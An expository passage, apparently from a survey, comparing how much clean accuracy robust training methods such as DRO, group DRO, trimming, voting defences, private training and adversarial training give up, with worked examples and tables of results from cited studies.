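In the example, most of the loss in accuracy comes from the adversary's ability to add probability to the worst outcome. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) separates the total-variation worst case into this move and deleting probability from the best-fitted outcomes. If the adversary can only delete, the objective is the tail average, which at $r=0.1$ leads to a constant of 0.111 and raises the mean loss on clean data by about 0.0001. If it can only add, the objective is $(1-r)$ times the mean loss plus $r$ times the maximum, which leads to a constant of 0.19 and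 an increase of 0.0081. Both moves together produce an increase of 0.01. Experiments that train on a tail average therefore understate how much accuracy the full total-variation objective would lose at the same radius.

Hu and colleagues also consider limited model classes. Any stationary point of worst-case training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which responds more strongly to badly fitted records. For the tail average, this steeper loss is $\max(\ell-\tau,0)$. They argue that in classification, a steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers without making the error rate more robust.

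Their experiments tested linear classifiers on 50 random splits of each of eight datasets, with a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5 (a total-variation shift of up to 0.5). Worst-case training had a higher average test error than ERM on all eight datasets. The difference ranged from 0.1 percentage points on adult (ERM error 15.3%) to 5.6 points on satimage (ERM error 25.2%). By their first theorem, a classifier with a higher ordinary error also has a worst-case error at least as high, so worst-case training reduced clean accuracy without making these classifiers more robust.

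### Limited models and fewer effective records

A limited choice of models can turn higher loss into more errors. Suppose a learner uses cross-entropy with two labels, so a loss above about 0.69 means a wrong prediction. The worst case below is over a restricted ball of radius 0.1.

| Classifier | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Clean error | Mean loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
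| A | 0.1 | 3.0 | 10% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15% | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.2 | 10% | 0.39 | 0.48 |

If only A and B are available, ERM chooses A, but pessimistic training chooses B because A's mistakes are so confident. Choosing B raises the clean error from 10% to 15% and the worst-case error from 20% to 25%. If the class also contains C, which is as accurate as A and as cautious as B, pessimistic training chooses C and the clean error stays at 10%. A more flexible class is more likely to contain such a model, but it also brings the learner closer to a perfect fit, at which reweighting stops mattering.

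Unequal weights also waste data. If $N$ records have weights $w_i$ and their gradients are independent and equally variable, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of

$$\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

records. Training on the worst-fitted fraction $q$ thus uses $qN$ records. Just Train Twice, when it marks a tenth of 10,000 records and counts each of them 20 times, has the precision of about 2,060. The total-variation update described earlier, which counts 8,999 records once and one record 1,001 times, has the precision of only 99.

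Voting methods more obviously reduce the data available to each classifier, because they train each one on a separate part of the training set. Private training adds noise, which has the same effect as having fewer records. Extra data would reduce all of these losses in accuracy, but classifier B would still be worse than A however much data the learner had.

### A radius that is too large

In the running example, ERM's average extra loss from sampling is $0.09/N$, which is 0.01 with nine records. If no shift occurs, a learner that uses a radius of 0.1 has the same extra loss even with unlimited data.

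Robust training might reduce overfitting enough to offset its loss of accuracy on clean data. Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, study this possibility for DRO, regularization and related methods when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They compare each method's excess loss, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible, with that of ERM. For the ratio of the method's excess loss to ERM's to settle below 1 as the sample grows, the method has to use correct outside information that bears on the decision in the right way, and its adjustment must not shrink as the sample grows. Otherwise, any improvement becomes negligible relative to ERM's excess loss.

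According to Lam and Wang, DRO with a χ² ball can significantly improve least-squares regression if the data follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, but not if they are normal. For regression with absolute errors, the reverse holds. Where DRO gives no significant improvement, tuning the radius cannot produce one, except perhaps in small samples, where the higher-order terms may be large enough to notice.

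A ball can also be too large because it includes outcomes that never occur, as when the learner in the running example allows for outcomes up to 10. Chen and colleagues reduce the resulting drop in accuracy by estimating a bounded region that holds most of the clean data and confining the added probability to it. They score each record by its distance from the centre of the data and take a high quantile of the scores as the region's edge. With 1,000 records set aside for this step, they can certify with 95% confidence that the region holds about 95.7% of the clean distribution. A separate assumption about the tails limits the loss from the part outside the region.

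In reported tests on an inventory problem with heavy-tailed demand, California house prices and CivilComments, the method performed better on new data than older forms of DRO. It protects a learner with clean training data against later contamination. Extreme records that a minority has already planted in the training set may also stretch the region.

### Real examples that look like bad ones

Trimming also reduces accuracy when the suspect records are genuine. In the running example, trimming and pessimistic training have the same average clean loss, 0.10, which hides their opposite effects on the subgroup. Compared with ERM, trimming raises the loss on each genuine 1 from 0.81 to 1.00, while pessimistic training lowers it to 0.64.

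This is the main reason to report accuracy by group as well as on average. A method can also give up some average accuracy to improve accuracy for a small group, and the average alone would show only the loss.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

When accuracy is measured by counting errors, the result that robustness does not reduce accuracy on clean data depends on an adversary who can shift the data in any direction. A learner who knows something about the direction of the shift faces a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a simple model of this situation, in which one feature always reflects the true label and a second, spurious feature agrees with the label in most training cases.

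Suppose a classifier uses two features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 or −1. The sign of the first feature's mean always matches the label, while that of the second, spurious feature matches it 95% of the time. A classifier that adds the two features is right 92.1% of the time when the signs agree and 50% of the time when they disagree, so its clean accuracy is 90.0%. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature is right 84.1% of the time in both cases. If the two cases become equally common, a shift of 0.45 in total variation, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 71.1% and the second's stays at 84.1%. Ignoring the spurious feature protects against this shift but lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points, because the feature is informative in clean data.

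Three benchmarks have this structure. Waterbirds pairs bird type with background, CelebA pairs hair colour with gender, and CivilComments contains comments that mention different identities. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives the following accuracies for ERM and for group DRO, which needs a group label for every training record.

| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
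|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO lost 2.2 to 4.6 points of average accuracy and gained 14 to 42 points in the worst group. DRO trained without group labels did much worse in the 2021 *DORO* experiments, which did not include Waterbirds. On CelebA, χ² training lost 11 points on average and gained 14 in the worst group, and on CivilComments, tail-average training did not beat ERM. These results still relied on group labels in the validation set.

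We can roughly estimate how large a shift would justify each method. Suppose every model is least accurate on the same CelebA group, which makes up 1% of the clean data, and accuracy within each group stays fixed. Group DRO then has higher overall accuracy than ERM once that group exceeds about 6% of the data, a shift of 0.05 in total variation. The χ² method has higher accuracy than ERM only once the group exceeds about 45%, a shift of 0.44.

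Hu and colleagues found the same contrast in their experiments when they limited the adversary to changing the mix of known classes. On the adult dataset, DRO with this restriction raised the ordinary error from ERM's 15.3% to 18.7% and lowered the error under the worst mix of classes from 30.4% to 19.1%. Without the restriction, DRO had nearly the same errors as ERM on both measures.

The ERM baseline is itself unstable. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) gives worst-group accuracies for a standard ERM model and for a stronger one:

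| ERM model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Stronger | 77.9% | 66.5% | 69.4% |

With the other two studies, this makes four ERM figures for CelebA's worst group, ranging from 46.9% to 66.5%. That range of nearly 20 points exceeds the gain from tail-average or χ² training, and the strongest ERM model matches the 66.4% that tail-average training reached in the *DORO* experiments. On CivilComments it comes within a point of group DRO. A gain of ten points over a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence for the robust methods, although the match does not prove them useless, because the models come from different studies.

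Recent comparisons account more carefully for the information each method uses. *ProME* (2026) sorts its competitors by whether they use group labels in training or validation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) chooses settings and stopping times by worst-group validation accuracy, as is common, but also changes the data within the smallest groups. A moderate change in the mix of bird species within Waterbirds' minority group notably reduced the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods. Group labels therefore protect against the shifts they describe but may do little against others.

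### Costs by method

The next table sets the measured costs side by side. A negative cost is a gain.

| Method | Source | Dataset | Change it allows for | Baseline | Accuracy, baseline to method | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | Hu and colleagues | Adult | Reweighting, radius 0.5 | ERM | 84.7% to 84.6% | 0.1 |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | Hu and colleagues | Satimage | Reweighting, radius 0.5 | ERM | 74.8% to 69.2% | 5.6 |
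| Group DRO | *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* | CelebA | New mix of known groups | ERM | 95.3% to 92.9% | 2.4 |
| χ² DRO | *DORO* | CelebA | Reweighting | ERM | 95.0% to 83.9% | 11.1 |
| χ² DRO with trimming | *DORO* | CelebA | Reweighting and outliers | ERM | 95.0% to 82.2% | 12.8 |
| Gradient filtering | *Sever* | Spam | 1% corrupted records | Training on uncorrupted data | 97.0% to 92.6% | 4.4 |
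| Vote of 250 classifiers | Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 | 5 insertions or deletions | Vote of 50 | 70.2% to 55.7% | 14.5 |
| Vote of 1,000, labels only | Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 | 392 false labels | Vote of 50 | 90.9% to 89.0% | 1.9 |
| Private training, ε = 1 | Solanki and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Any change by one contributor | No privacy | 86% to 44% | 42 |
| Private training, ε = 1 | Solanki and colleagues | MNIST | Any change by one contributor | No privacy | 100% to 95% | 5 |
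| Total-variation DPO | Mandal and colleagues | Unified-Feedback | Shift of 0.2 | Ordinary DPO | 60.9% to 61.7% | −0.8 |

Few of these rows can be compared directly. The two χ² rows can, because they come from the same experiment. The group DRO row uses the same dataset and has almost the same ERM accuracy, but group DRO was trained with group labels. The *Sever* row describes a model trained on corrupted data, so its 4.4 points include damage that the filter failed to prevent as well as any loss from filtering.

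Both voting rows use another vote as the baseline, which already loses some accuracy, so the loss relative to a single classifier is probably larger. The undefended 86% from the privacy experiments can't serve as the single-classifier baseline because it comes from a different model. The label-only row also applies only if nobody has altered the images.

The methods differ even more in the size of the changes they allow for than in the datasets they use. Five insertions or deletions are 0.01% of CIFAR-10, while a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5 allows up to half of the probability to move. No row gives the accuracy lost on clean data at a total-variation radius of 0.02, which someone who suspects that 2% of their records are false would need.

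### Small changes to every input

Much of the literature on robustness and accuracy concerns a different adversary, who can move every input by a small distance ε but cannot replace any record. Adversarial training defends against this adversary by minimizing the model's loss on inputs moved in the most harmful way within that distance. Moving every input slightly can produce a total-variation distance of 1, so the drop in accuracy measured for one adversary is weak evidence of the drop for the other.

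A total-variation adversary can turn a share $r$ of cases into errors wherever the classifier draws its boundary, so moving the boundary gives no protection. An adversary who can only move each input by up to ε threatens only the cases within ε of the boundary. A learner can reduce that threat by moving the boundary to where fewer cases lie, even though the new position is slightly less accurate on clean data. This trade-off remains even when the loss only counts errors.

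Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, calculate how far the boundary moves when the learner may choose any classifier. With one input and two labels, the robust boundary $t$ satisfies

$$\rho_0(t-\varepsilon)=\rho_1(t+\varepsilon),$$

where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the densities of the two labels and label 1 lies to the right. The most accurate boundary is where the densities are equal. If $\rho_0$ falls and $\rho_1$ rises around that point, the robust boundary is less than ε away from it. In higher dimensions, Morris and colleagues prove that the boundary moves by at most order ε if it is smooth and order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. An earlier bound of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ was nearly empty for data with many dimensions $d$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=100$ it gives 0.96, compared with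 0.01 and 0.1 for the new rates.

These figures are distances between boundaries, and the resulting increase in error rate can be much smaller. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input $x$ has label 1 with probability $x$. The best boundary is 0.5, with an error of 25%. Moving it to 0.55 raises the error only to 25.25%, because the labels near the boundary are almost evenly split.

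Earlier researchers had constructed problems in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. Morris and colleagues attribute much of this conflict to classifiers that are too simple, as with classifiers A and B above. However, their result for finite samples requires the number of records to grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$, which is on the order of $10^{15}$ for ten dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

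Training a classifier to resist small changes to its inputs can also make it less robust to changes in how common each group is. In the model of Wang and colleagues, training on perturbed inputs often makes the classifier rely more on the spurious feature, so accuracy falls when the groups become equally common. But when the spurious correlation is moderate and the adversary may change each coordinate by a fixed amount, this training can reduce that reliance. The same can happen under a strong correlation if the genuine feature is easier to learn. These results hold for linear classifiers on synthetic data.
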